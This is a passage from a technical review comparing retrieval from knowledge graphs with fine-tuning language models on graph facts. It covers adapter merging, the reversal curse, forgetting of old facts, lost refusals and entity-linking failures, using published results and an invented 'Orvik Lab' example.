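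Merging adapters can itself lower scores. Back and colleagues merged only adapters for the papers that the questions came from, which removed selection errors. Scores were highest with one adapter and fell steadily as they merged more, up to five. This is a serious problem when a graph is split by entity, because multi-hop questions may need several adapters at once.

### How much time adapters save

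Back and colleagues also timed sets of adapters in their test on a long story. When the adapters were already in memory, merging three of them for each question took less total time than putting the whole story in the prompt each time. Loading adapters from disk for every question was considerably slower. Back and colleagues did not time adapters together with retrieved text, but the model has to process the text as well in that case, so the combination loses much of the time saved.

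Su and colleagues estimate that Parametric RAG saves more computation than its training uses once there are more than twice as many questions as documents. That assumes six retrieved passages per question. With three, the number they used in their tests, the same calculation gives a threshold of four questions per document.

### Adapters and text together

Back and colleagues conclude that combining LoRA with text in the prompt works better than using either one alone. Their results support this for some models and tests but not others. They used two sets of questions about long documents. NarrativeQA contains questions about stories, and each answer is scored by how closely its wording matches a reference. QuALITY is multiple-choice. In one version, a single adapter covered a whole document. In the merged version, they split the document into chunks, trained an adapter on each and merged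 the three most relevant with TIES.

| Method | NarrativeQA, Llama 3.1 8B | QuALITY, Llama 3.1 8B | NarrativeQA, Qwen3-8B | QuALITY, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 27.05 | 42.42 | 25.78 | 44.10 |
| Retrieved passages | 29.20 | 63.79 | 31.15 | 64.53 |
| One adapter + passages | 32.18 | 42.42 | 31.37 | 44.10 |
| Three adapters + passages | 35.55 | 60.34 | 37.64 | 64.31 |
| Full text | 33.81 | 70.20 | 35.22 | 72.89 |
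| One adapter + full text | 35.39 | 64.12 | 32.34 | 67.49 |
| Three adapters + full text | 38.78 | 69.22 | 37.23 | 76.26 |

On NarrativeQA, adding three adapters to Llama with retrieved passages raised its score from 29.20 to 35.55. On QuALITY, adding one adapter to Llama with passages seems to have lowered its score from 63.79 to 42.42. The 42.42 is suspicious because it is exactly what the adapter scored without passages, and the scores with and without passages also match for the other three models in the experiment. Either someone copied the wrong row into the table, or the passages had no effect, perhaps because they never reached the model.

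Even without that row, every combination of adapters and text scored below the same text alone for Llama on QuALITY. Adding three adapters helped Qwen3-8B when the prompt contained the full text, but not when it contained retrieved passages. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B rose from 43.43 with passages alone to 54.99 with passages and three adapters. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) cites Back and colleagues as evidence that adapters and text in the prompt are largely complementary, which is too strong a reading of these scores.

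When combining training with retrieval does help, the facts stored in the adapter may not be the reason. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on each of 150 Wikipedia articles. With the article in the prompt, average F1 was 0.504 without an adapter and 0.822 with the article's own adapter. But in tests on collections of 16 or more articles, a random adapter trained on another article produced 82% of that gain. Nearly all the adapters had learned much the same skill of pulling a short answer out of whatever text they were given.

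To test for stored facts, the researchers took the article away and asked the model to fill in a blank in a sentence. The right adapter raised recall by 0.094, while a random one produced 2% of that gain, which was indistinguishable from zero. Merging 16 or more adapters kept 12% to 16% of the gain, compared with 94% for one adapter trained on all the articles. The original model could already fill in many of the blanks, which left less room for improvement than private facts would.

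Su and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they began by training their adapters on 600 practice questions from the benchmarks, F1 on CWQ rose from 45.4 to 55.9. This gain came from practice with the type of question, and it is about as large as the adapters' whole lead over passages in the prompt. *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) addresses this overlap between task and facts by training one shared adapter for the task and a separate one for each document's facts, so that merging adapters does not apply the task training several times.

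The strongest case for combining the two is therefore for training the model to search and read while leaving the facts in the graph. GraphRAFT gained most of its accuracy from a tenth of its training questions, and facts can be added to the graph without retraining the model. This approach requires training questions similar to those people will later ask, and a graph whose relations change little. RoG, for example, failed on graphs with unfamiliar relations. Clemedtson and Shi acknowledge that GraphRAFT needs an existing set of questions and answers, which an organisation with a new private graph may not have.

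Training the model on the facts as well as retrieving them could still help when the retriever misses a triple. To show that it does, researchers would need to compare the adapter with one trained on unrelated facts, giving both the same retrieved triples. Luo, Wan and colleagues did not make that comparison for their graph. In *Mostly Reading*, the adapter trained on unrelated facts did nearly as well as the one trained on the relevant facts whenever the text was in the prompt.

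## Which method answers more questions correctly

Retrieval has beaten ordinary fine-tuning in most direct comparisons, but nearly all of them used facts from text rather than a graph. In the clearest exception, from January 2026, fine-tuned models scored well above retrieval. Those models had also practised the test's format, so it is unclear how much of their lead came from new facts.

### The early comparisons

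Ovadia and colleagues ran one of the first head-to-head tests of retrieval and fine-tuning in their 2023 paper, which defined knowledge injection. They gave Wikipedia articles to three open 7-billion-parameter models, either by training the models on the text or by retrieving passages from it. The models were trained only to predict the next token, with no questions.

On five subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, retrieval beat training in 28 of 30 comparisons, typically by about 4 points. That lead is less certain than it looks because Ovadia and colleagues tried several numbers of retrieved passages and reported the best score for each test. Mistral 7B's anatomy score, for example, ranged from 61.5% to 68.1% depending on the number of passages.

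The models' training data probably included much of this exam material. Another test used 910 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 wrote about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the training data ended. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would score 25.

| Model | Untouched | Trained on text | Trained on text and ten paraphrases | Retrieval |
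|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 |

Here retrieval answered far more questions correctly than fine-tuning. The test suits retrieval because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage in the collection the retriever searched. Training on paraphrases clearly helped, and accuracy kept rising as Ovadia and colleagues added more. Combining fine-tuning with retrieval did worse than retrieval alone for all three models.

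Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, came closer to testing knowledge-graph facts, with questions drawn largely from Wikidata triples. Each question asks for a single fact, such as the city where someone was born. The source material was still text, taken from the summaries at the top of the relevant Wikipedia articles. A language model turned the summaries into question-answer pairs, and the researchers trained twelve models on the pairs, mostly with a memory-saving form of LoRA. The models had to write out their answers instead of choosing from options.

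On PopQA, one of the three question sets, Mistral 7B answered 21.5% of questions correctly without fine-tuning or retrieval and 30.7% after fine-tuning. It answered 80.3% correctly with the summary in the prompt, and about 60% with the best passage from a real retriever. Fine-tuning raised Llama 3 8B's score only from 32.5% to 32.8%, but the model reached 81.3% with the summary. Retrieval helped most with questions about the least popular entities, whose facts most resemble an organisation's private facts.

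Training may have done poorly partly because nothing ensured that the generated questions covered the facts in the test. A developer who starts from a graph can avoid this by writing questions for every triple, as Fonseka and Jha did. The gap that Soudani and colleagues found may therefore make training on triples look weaker than it is.

### A win for training on questions

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and a version of Llama 2 7B tuned to follow instructions on two sets of multiple-choice questions that require combining facts. QASC covers school science and has eight options per question. The other set, which they built, has more than 10,000 four-option questions about events in 2024, after the period covered by the models' training data.

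The events set draws on Wikipedia descriptions of events in the United States, cut into pieces of 200 tokens. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each wrote two questions about every piece. DeepSeek-R1's questions were used for training and GPT-4's for testing.

Each model took the test in four conditions:

- The untouched model chose an answer without help.
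- For training on raw text, the researchers trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter to predict the next token of the Wikipedia articles.
- For retrieval, a search found 20 passages and a second model narrowed them to four. The prompt contained these and three worked examples, and the language model itself had no extra training.
- For training on questions, the researchers trained a rank-16 adapter together with a classification head, an output layer that gives each option a score instead of predicting the next word.

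These are the results on the events set, as percentages:

| Model | Untouched | Raw text | Retrieval | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

Retrieval more than doubled every score, and training on questions added another 13 to 16 points. Training on raw text did little, as in the earlier studies, but the raw-text training here was weak. The adapters changed only part of the attention mechanism, whereas Back and colleagues found that adapters on the feed-forward matrices memorise more. Yang and colleagues also report cutting training sequences to 300 tokens, although the articles were split into overlapping pieces of 1,000. If that limit applied to the articles, the models were trained on less than two fifths of the text.

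### Facts or format?

Mistral could have reached 81.3% in several ways without its adapter having stored the events of 2024, so the score isn't strong evidence for training.

The trained models had practised choosing among four options on thousands of examples, with an output layer made for the purpose, while the retrieval models had three examples in the prompt. Mistral and the plain version of Llama 2 are base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so some of their errors probably came from the task's format rather than missing knowledge.

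The QASC results suggest that practice in answering questions matters a great deal. After training on questions, Mistral's average accuracy across the seven science subjects rose 45 points, from 35% to 80%, compared with a gain of 54 points on the events set. The models had probably already read about much of the general science that QASC covers, so a gain of this size evidently does not require many new facts.

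A classifier can also learn patterns in how the questions were written. If the right option tends to be longer or more specific than the wrong ones, the classifier can score well without using any facts about the event. Using different models to write the training and test questions reduces this risk, but the two sets may still share some patterns.

The adapter may well have learned facts too, because the training and test questions came from the same short pieces of text. A piece of 200 tokens is about 150 words, and two models that each write two questions about it will often ask about the same thing. But this learning could be rather narrow. For example, a training question might ask in which country the director of Orvik Lab was born, and a test question might ask which country the head of Orvik Lab comes from. A model can answer the second by connecting "Orvik Lab" with "Norland", without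 learning anything about Mara Voss or Tarn.

One control would separate these explanations. The researchers could train the same adapter and classification head on questions about *other* events, then test it on the original questions without any passages. Then

gain from format = accuracy after training on other events − accuracy when untouched

gain from facts = accuracy after training on the same events − accuracy after training on other events.

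If training on other events brought Mistral to 70%, only about 11 points of its 54-point gain would come from facts about the tested events. Nearly all of the gain would come from those facts if Mistral stayed near 28%. Some of it could still come from narrow matches like the one between Orvik Lab and Norland, so the test should also include questions that ask about each event in ways the training questions did not.

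A fair comparison with the 81.3% would give retrieval the same practice, by training a model on questions about other events with retrieved passages in the prompt, then testing it with passages about the new ones. Yang and colleagues did not combine training and retrieval in any condition, so their results do not show which method is better once both models have been trained on this kind of question.

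### A test on news from 2025

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *RING*, came closer to separating the effect of learning facts from the effect of learning the answer format. They collected about 170,000 Chinese news documents from June and July 2025 and had a language model translate them into English. They started from Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which predate the news. Their method, also called RING, trains a model on all the documents and then has it practise answering questions. The practice questions and the 10,000 test questions come from different documents, so practice could teach the model how to answer but not the facts being tested.

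RING is much larger than a LoRA adapter. It copies the feed-forward weights in the model's layers, leaves one copy unchanged and trains the other on the news. A small network called a router selects which copy processes each token. To answer a question, the model first writes out the piece of news it recalls, usually about 200 tokens, and then answers from it. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewards the model for recalling the right piece as well as for answering correctly.

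The table gives the percentage of English questions answered correctly. The best retrieval system found ten passages and used a second model to pick three of them.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| LoRA | 21.4 | 22.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.9 | 28.8 |
| Retrieval, best single passage | 33.8 | 31.8 |
| Best retrieval system | 39.5 | 38.3 |
| RING | 35.1 | 41.2 |

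Ordinary training stored facts, since LoRA roughly tripled the original model's score, but it still scored well below retrieval. LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning, as it had in GRAFT's test on scientific papers. In English, RING beat the best retrieval system with the larger model. In Chinese, it lost by 9 points with the smaller model and 2 with the larger.

Xu and colleagues' result shows that trained-in knowledge can compete with retrieval on a large collection of new facts. The win over retrieval is less certain, because RING was trained with reinforcement learning on thousands of news questions and the models that read retrieved passages apparently were not. Without that training, the 8-billion-parameter version of RING scored 28.4% instead of 35.1%. The best retrieval system also did slightly worse with the larger model, which is odd because the larger model should read at least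 as well as the smaller one. Without that drop, RING's lead in English would be under 2 points.

### The reversal problem

A model fine-tuned on a fact stated in one order may be unable to recall it in the reverse order. This weakness may not show up in average multiple-choice scores.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with invented celebrities in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The name always came first for some celebrities, and the description always came first for others. They then asked the model questions in both orders.

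| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. This failure appeared in Llama 1 and every size of GPT-3 tested, and training a soft prompt instead of the weights did not fix it. It also persisted when the training data included facts about other celebrities in both orders, so the model did not learn a general rule that such facts can be reversed.

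However, models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. This gives retrieval an advantage that doesn't depend on how many facts an adapter can hold.

On the Orvik graph, suppose that a developer trains a model on one sentence per triple: "The director of Orvik Lab is Mara Voss", "Mara Voss was born in Tarn" and "Tarn is in Norland". Berglund and colleagues' results suggest the following:

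| Question | Order of recall | Trained model | Model with the triples in its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the director of Orvik Lab? | Lab to director | Probably right | Right |
| Which laboratory does Mara Voss direct? | Director to lab | Probably wrong | Right |
| In which country was the director of Orvik Lab born? | Lab to director to town to country | Right only if it can link the facts | Right |
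| Which laboratory has a director born in Norland? | Country to town to director to lab | Almost certainly wrong | Right |

Which questions the model can answer depends on the word order in the training text, not the direction of the arrow in the graph. If the developer's template had produced "Mara Voss directs Orvik Lab", the model would probably answer the second question but fail the first and the three-hop question about the director's country of birth. Two equally accurate templates could therefore give very different scores on the same test.

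Reversing a fact means swapping its entities and inverting its relation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) writes a fact as A R B and its reverse as B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. For example, the reverse of "Mara Voss was born in Tarn" is "Tarn is the birthplace of Mara Voss", not "Tarn was born in Mara Voss".

Retrieval has its own difficulty with backward questions, because the system still has to find the right triples. Mara Voss has one birthplace, but thousands of people may have been born in Norland. A search that starts from the country has to pick out the one who directs a laboratory. A database query can do this easily, but a retriever that keeps only the 200 most promising triples might drop the ones it needs.

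### Later tests of reversal

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of the two methods on reversal. The researchers either trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt. On Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, the model with the data in its prompt got nearly every reversal right, while the trained model got almost none. The trained model kept choosing names that had appeared as answers during training, whatever the question.

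Lampinen and colleagues found a smaller gap on another dataset they built, a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects with their properties. They replaced the real words with invented ones, such as "gruds" for dogs, and wrote the facts up as short articles. After ordinary training on these articles, the model did better than chance on reversals, though still worse than with articles in its prompt. They suggest that the model can also use related facts to infer the answer. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" may connect eagles with birds even though it never read "eagles are a type of bird".

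This matters for knowledge graphs because most of their entities have several triples. A model trained on a densely connected graph may show the reversal problem less than one trained on isolated facts about celebrities. The three Orvik triples contain no second route of this kind.

To address this problem, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training data, and added these to the training data. On questions about the celebrities, the fine-tuned model then did almost as well as the model that had the data in its prompt, and it did better on several parts of the invented hierarchy. Inferences about categories with only one fact in the training data remained hard for both methods.

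The experiments scored answers by comparing the model's probabilities for a few options, which is easier than asking it to write the answer. The prompt contained the entire dataset, or an eighth of the largest one, so there was no retriever that could miss relevant facts. The results therefore compare knowledge learned through training with near-ideal retrieval.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* investigates why reversal fails by training small models from scratch on invented families. A model that reads "A is the father of B" can learn to answer "Who is the son of A?" even if it has never read that B is the son of A, so it has evidently learned that "father" and "son" are inverses. It does poorly when it must start from B and produce A, the opposite order from the text. The paper attributes this failure to predicting text from left to right. Training on both orders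 largely removed the failure, and a diffusion language model, which does not have to generate words from left to right, did not show it.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) changed the training method instead of the data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, they trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, so "Mara Voss was born in Tarn" would also appear as "Tarn in born was Mara Voss". This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

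Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested another method on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model from 2025. They gave the model sentences with parts hidden and trained it to produce the complete sentences. Accuracy on reversed celebrity questions rose from about zero to 45.0%. It fell back to zero if the training never hid the entity that the reversed question asks for, because the model then had no practice producing that entity from the rest of the sentence.

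Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the model's internal states. The states for the forward and reverse versions of a fact were far apart, and a simple classifier could not distinguish the step between them from the step between two unrelated facts. The model seems to have stored the two versions as separate facts. If so, teaching an adapter every triple in both directions may use considerably more of its capacity than teaching each triple once, although their experiments did not measure this.

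A developer with a graph can still fix the reversal problem easily by adding reversed questions to the training set. Paraphrases will not help unless some of them change the order of the entities. Ovadia and colleagues hoped that varied paraphrases might ease the problem, but Berglund and colleagues wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the original order, and these did not help.

### The missing comparison on a graph

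No published test appears to compare graph retrieval with fine-tuning using the same knowledge graph and the same model, and report how many questions each method answers correctly. Luo, Wan and colleagues came close with their telecommunications graph, but they did not test the original model with the graph.

The closest work is WikiBigEdit, from *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025). They compared successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024, kept the new or changed triples, and used a language model to turn them into 506,035 question-answer pairs. Some test questions join two triples and leave out the entity in the middle. For example, a question can be about which company made the device that podcasts are named after, without mentioning the iPod.

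Thede and colleagues used these facts mainly to test knowledge editing, which changes selected weights to alter particular facts. They also tested retrieval and continued fine-tuning with LoRA, and found that both could do better than the specialised editing methods. Fine-tuning did best when they merged the newly trained weights with earlier ones. But the updates were question-answer pairs, not a graph to search, so the results provide little evidence of how well graph retrieval would have found the facts. Failure to find the facts was the main source of errors on GTSQA.

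Two other recent projects each cover part of the comparison. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) gives one model either passages of text or facts from a graph, but does not train the facts into its weights. *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation* (2026), on combustion science, plans to compare text retrieval, graph retrieval and fine-tuning, but so far tests only text retrieval.

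Results from text may not apply to graphs. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) measures how often the retrieved material contains the answer to questions from HotpotQA, a set based on Wikipedia. Text passages contained the answer 88.6% of the time, but triples that software had extracted from the text contained it only 39.2% of the time, partly because about a third of the answers were missing from the graph. A system that retrieves triples could therefore answer far fewer questions correctly than one that retrieves text, and perhaps than a model trained on the text.

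That loss does not occur when the graph is the original source, as with Wikidata or a company's own database. Training also benefits from such a graph, because a program can cover every triple in both directions. None of the early comparisons did this. Retrieval's large lead over training on plain text is therefore a poor guide to the size of its lead on a graph, if it has one.

A fair test would compare retrieval and fine-tuning on the same model, using a graph of invented or very recent facts. The fine-tuned version would have an adapter trained on questions about every triple, and the retrieval version would get the same amount of training on questions about a different graph. The test questions would cover relations in both directions and over several hops, and the model would have to write out its answers.

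## How each method fails when the source facts are correct

Both methods can give wrong answers even when every triple in the graph is true. A retrieval error, such as starting from the wrong entity, affects the answer to the current question. Fine-tuning can also worsen answers to questions unrelated to the new facts, and testing only the new facts won't detect this.

### What new facts do to old ones

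Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, gave this worry its standard test. They turned Wikidata triples into questions and measured how well PaLM 2-S, a Google model, already knew each answer. They used ten prompts per question, each with four worked examples. Every prompt produced one answer from the model's most likely tokens and 16 more with some randomness, for a total of 170. The results put each question in one of four classes:

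- **Highly known:** the most likely answer was right with all ten prompts.
- **Maybe known:** it was right with some prompts.
- **Weakly known:** it was never right, but at least one of the random answers was.
- **Unknown:** none of the 170 answers was right.

Gekhman and colleagues then trained the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and accuracy fell as it learned them. A simple formula fitted the results well:

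accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the shares of the training set that were known and unknown beforehand and that the model had learned by then. Accuracy also fell on relations that were absent from the training set, though less steeply.

Stopping after 5 to 10 passes through the data avoided most of the harm, but by then the model had learned few of the unknown facts. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known questions was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes. Early stopping therefore suits a developer who wants to teach a style of answering, but not one who wants to store a graph.

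### A small adapter and 21,036 questions

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with LoRA in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They made 21,036 questions from DBpedia triples and asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct each one with ten different prompts. The model was always right on 2,732 questions (highly known), sometimes right on 3,931 (maybe known) and never right on 14,373 (unknown).

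They trained rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward matrices, using between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts and ten passes through the data. Some training sets also included one or ten paraphrases of each new question, or one or ten highly known facts for each unknown fact. They then tested the model again on all 21,036 questions.

The adapters learned up to 500 new facts almost perfectly. With 3,000 new facts, the model answered 98% correctly when they were the only training data and 99% when each came with ten paraphrases. Adding ten known facts per new fact lowered this to 48%. New facts then made up only one in eleven training examples, and Pletenev and colleagues conclude that the known facts merely slow learning. The rank-1 adapter might also have lacked the capacity for more facts, and ten training passes are too few to tell.

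Side effects were measured by counting shifts between classes. A shift is positive when a question moves up, for example from unknown to maybe known, and negative when it moves down. The table shows only the most extreme shifts.

| New facts | Known facts added per new fact | Never right → always right | Always right → never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 111 | 409 |
| 10 | 1 | 140 | 709 |
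| 100 | 0 | 185 | 314 |
| 500 | 1 | 748 | 802 |
| 500 | 10 | 568 | 1,134 |

In the last row, the model lost 42% of the questions it had always answered correctly. The gains in the 500-fact rows look large partly because they can include the trained facts themselves.

Some of the losses may come from how answers were marked. For example, Pletenev and colleagues list a question about Amir Mokri's birthplace as a negative shift because the answer changed from "Iran" to "Tehran", which is more specific and not obviously wrong. Other losses are plain errors, such as changing the answer for the Swiss village of Gachnang's canton from Thurgau to Aargau.

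Training on just ten facts reduced the number of different answers the model gave across all the questions and prompts from 48,136 to 22,804. It answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times, or about 4% of the time, whereas the original model's most common answer, "Animalia", came up 661 times. The model was mostly not repeating what it had learned. Among the 409 lost questions, 29% received one of these overused answers, but only 4% received an answer from the training set. With 100 new facts, the variety of answers recovered. A very small training set, repeated ten times at a high learning rate, is apparently more likely to reduce variety than a larger one.

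### Paraphrases and known facts as protection

Pletenev and colleagues also ran the tuned models on two outside tests, MMLU and TruthfulQA. MMLU is the collection of exam questions that Ovadia and colleagues used, and TruthfulQA measures how often a model picks true answers over popular misconceptions. All figures are percentages, and the TruthfulQA scores are for questions with one correct option.

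| Training set | New facts learned | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.7 | 38.2 |
| 10 new facts | 100 | 61.5 | 30.5 |
| 10 new facts, 10 paraphrases each | 100 | 62.4 | 33.2 |
| 10 new facts, 10 known facts each | 100 | 65.3 | 31.9 |
| 500 new facts | 100 | 64.9 | 29.0 |
| 500 new facts, 10 paraphrases each | 100 | 56.6 | 34.3 |
| 500 new facts, 10 known facts each | 97 | 55.4 | 29.6 |
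| 3,000 new facts | 98 | 57.9 | 29.4 |
| 3,000 new facts, 10 paraphrases each | 99 | 44.1 | 30.5 |
| 3,000 new facts, 10 known facts each | 48 | 55.4 | 26.3 |

Paraphrases help the model learn new facts faster by giving it more practice with them, but they don't rehearse old facts. Training on known facts does, and adding one known fact for each new fact gave the fewest negative shifts overall for sets of 50, 100 and 500 new facts. However, the known facts take up training time that could go to new ones.

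Adding paraphrases or known facts lowered MMLU scores in the larger sets, probably because both lengthen training. Ten extra examples per fact mean eleven times as many updates to the adapter, all of them rewarding short answers to short questions. Pletenev and colleagues did not test equally long training without the additions, so their results don't separate the effect of training length from the effect of the examples' content. It is also unclear why paraphrases protected TruthfulQA scores better than known facts did.

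With 3,000 new facts, positive shifts outnumbered negative ones only in the training sets with added known facts. Some of those added facts came from the 2,732 highly known questions used to test for forgetting, so the model had been trained on part of the test. This overlap weakens the evidence for adding known facts.

### Why old answers change

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) added a control that Pletenev and colleagues lacked, a model trained only on known facts. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts from Wikidata and tested it on other facts it had known well before training. Accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. The control ended at 96%, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

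The damage was somewhat smaller in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which ended 11 to 12 points below the same models trained only on known facts. On facts these models had known less firmly, accuracy fell by 18 to 19 points. The trend with size is encouraging, but the sizes tested are too close together to forecast results for the far larger models of late 2026. LoRA gave little protection, as the 1.5-billion-parameter model finished at 81% with rank 16 and 83% with rank 64, compared with 78% for full fine-tuning.

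To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million places with blended names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million with codes lowered it by at most 4, although the model learned both sets equally well.

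That result counts against the idea that the model had simply run out of room. Kaplan and colleagues propose that similar names have similar internal vectors, so that an update for one also affects the other:

change in an old answer's score ≈ push from the new fact × similarity of the two names' vectors.

Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes it more likely to place Milan in Greece. If this explanation is right, a graph of part numbers should be safer to train on than a graph of people and towns, and names like Tarn and Norland would be among the riskier names.

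They also found a way to reduce the damage. After one pass through the known facts, they froze a copy of the model. They then trained the original on all the facts and penalised it when its output probabilities drifted from the copy's:

loss = loss on the training answers + λ × divergence from the copy,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method, called self-distillation, kept accuracy on old facts at 91%, while the model learned 93% of the new ones, compared with 95% under ordinary training. Forgetting on this scale is therefore avoidable, at least for a few thousand facts.

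Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented people, some of whom it had already learned about in an earlier round of training. Learning about new people made the model attend less to the name in the question and rely more on the words around it. As a result, accuracy fell more on tasks with similar wording (17% to 19%) than on tasks with different wording (6% to 7%). Whether the tasks had the same meaning made little difference.

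This matters for training sets made from graphs, because a program that uses one template per relation repeats the same wording thousands of times. Training on "Where was Mara Voss born?" and many similar questions might do the most harm to the model's answers to other questions about birthplaces. Varied templates might limit the spread of this harm, though Dang and colleagues did not test that.

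They did find that the order of the examples matters. When known facts made up the last 20% of training, the model was nearly as accurate on old facts as one trained only on known facts. The same examples helped less when shuffled among the new ones. That may be one reason the known facts in Pletenev and colleagues' training sets gave such uneven protection.

### Models that stop declining to answer

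Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct declined to answer 3,189 (15%) of Pletenev and colleagues' questions, with replies such as "I couldn't find any information". Fine-tuning on a single new fact cut the number of declined questions to 758, and nearly every larger training set cut it to zero or one.

The original model already refused too rarely, since it could not answer 68% of the questions and declined only 15%. Some of the positive shifts came from lost refusals, because the trained model attempted questions it had previously declined and got a few right. But for a private graph, a refusal is often the best answer. If asked who directs a laboratory that isn't in the graph, a model trained on the Orvik triples should decline, but after this kind of training it would probably invent a name.

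*SEAT* (2025), which proposes a tuning method meant to preserve refusals, found the same loss in Llama 3 8B Instruct after both LoRA and full fine-tuning on invented facts. By contrast, *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that general supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences mostly made a Llama 3.1 model better at declining unanswerable questions. Later reinforcement learning on mathematics and checkable instructions made it worse.

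The content of the training examples probably explains much of the difference. Every example in Pletenev and colleagues' training sets paired a question with an answer, so none trained the model to decline. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know", their model answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right, compared with 43% when it answered everything. Accuracy also held up through 50 passes.

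Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, went further and removed from the training answers any claim that the model could not consistently recall before this training. On 500 requests for biographies, Qwen 3 4B's refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36% to 56%. But the number of supported claims halved, so the model became more cautious without becoming more knowledgeable.

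Both remedies work by keeping new facts out of the training answers, but the purpose of training on a graph is to teach the model new facts. A developer could instead train the model on the graph's facts and train it to refuse questions the graph doesn't cover, though the experiments by Gekhman, Becker and their colleagues do not show how well that would work.

### Where graph retrieval breaks down

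For graph retrieval to answer the Orvik question, four things have to go right in turn:

P(correct from the graph) = P(right entity) × P(triples are in the graph) × P(retriever finds them) × P(model uses them),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If each were 95%, the system would answer only 81% of questions correctly from the graph. The model might still get some of the others right from memory.

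**Wrong entity links.** Suppose the graph also contains Orvik Labs, a photographic company whose director was born in Pell. A system that links the question to this company will retrieve true triples and follow a sensible path, but name the wrong country.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S-Path-RAG*, measured how much harm wrong links do. Their system searches for paths through the graph, scores them and feeds the best ones to the language model as vectors. It keeps several candidate entities for each name and gives less weight to paths through doubtful ones:

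adjusted weight = original weight × ∏ c^ρ,

where c is the linker's confidence in each entity on the path, from 0 to 1, and ρ sets how much doubt counts. If the model is unsure of its answer, the system can check a particular triple or search again from other entities.

When Fu and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the correct entities with similar candidates, S-Path-RAG kept 92.1% of its normal F1 and RoG kept 80.5%. They report one figure per system for the whole range, so it is unclear how quickly accuracy falls as linking gets worse. The language model's own knowledge probably raises both scores, since RoG kept 70% of its WebQSP F1 without retrieved paths. In a harder test, Fu and colleagues removed the correct entity and let the system start from similar ones. S-Path-RAG then scored 78.3%, apparently as a share of its normal F1, and a competing system, GNN-RAG, scored 65.2%.

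They also classified 200 of S-Path-RAG's failures on WebQSP and CWQ:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong entity link | 34% |
| High score for a plausible but wrong path | 28% |
| Search stopped too early | 22% |
| Answer lay beyond the four-hop limit | 16% |

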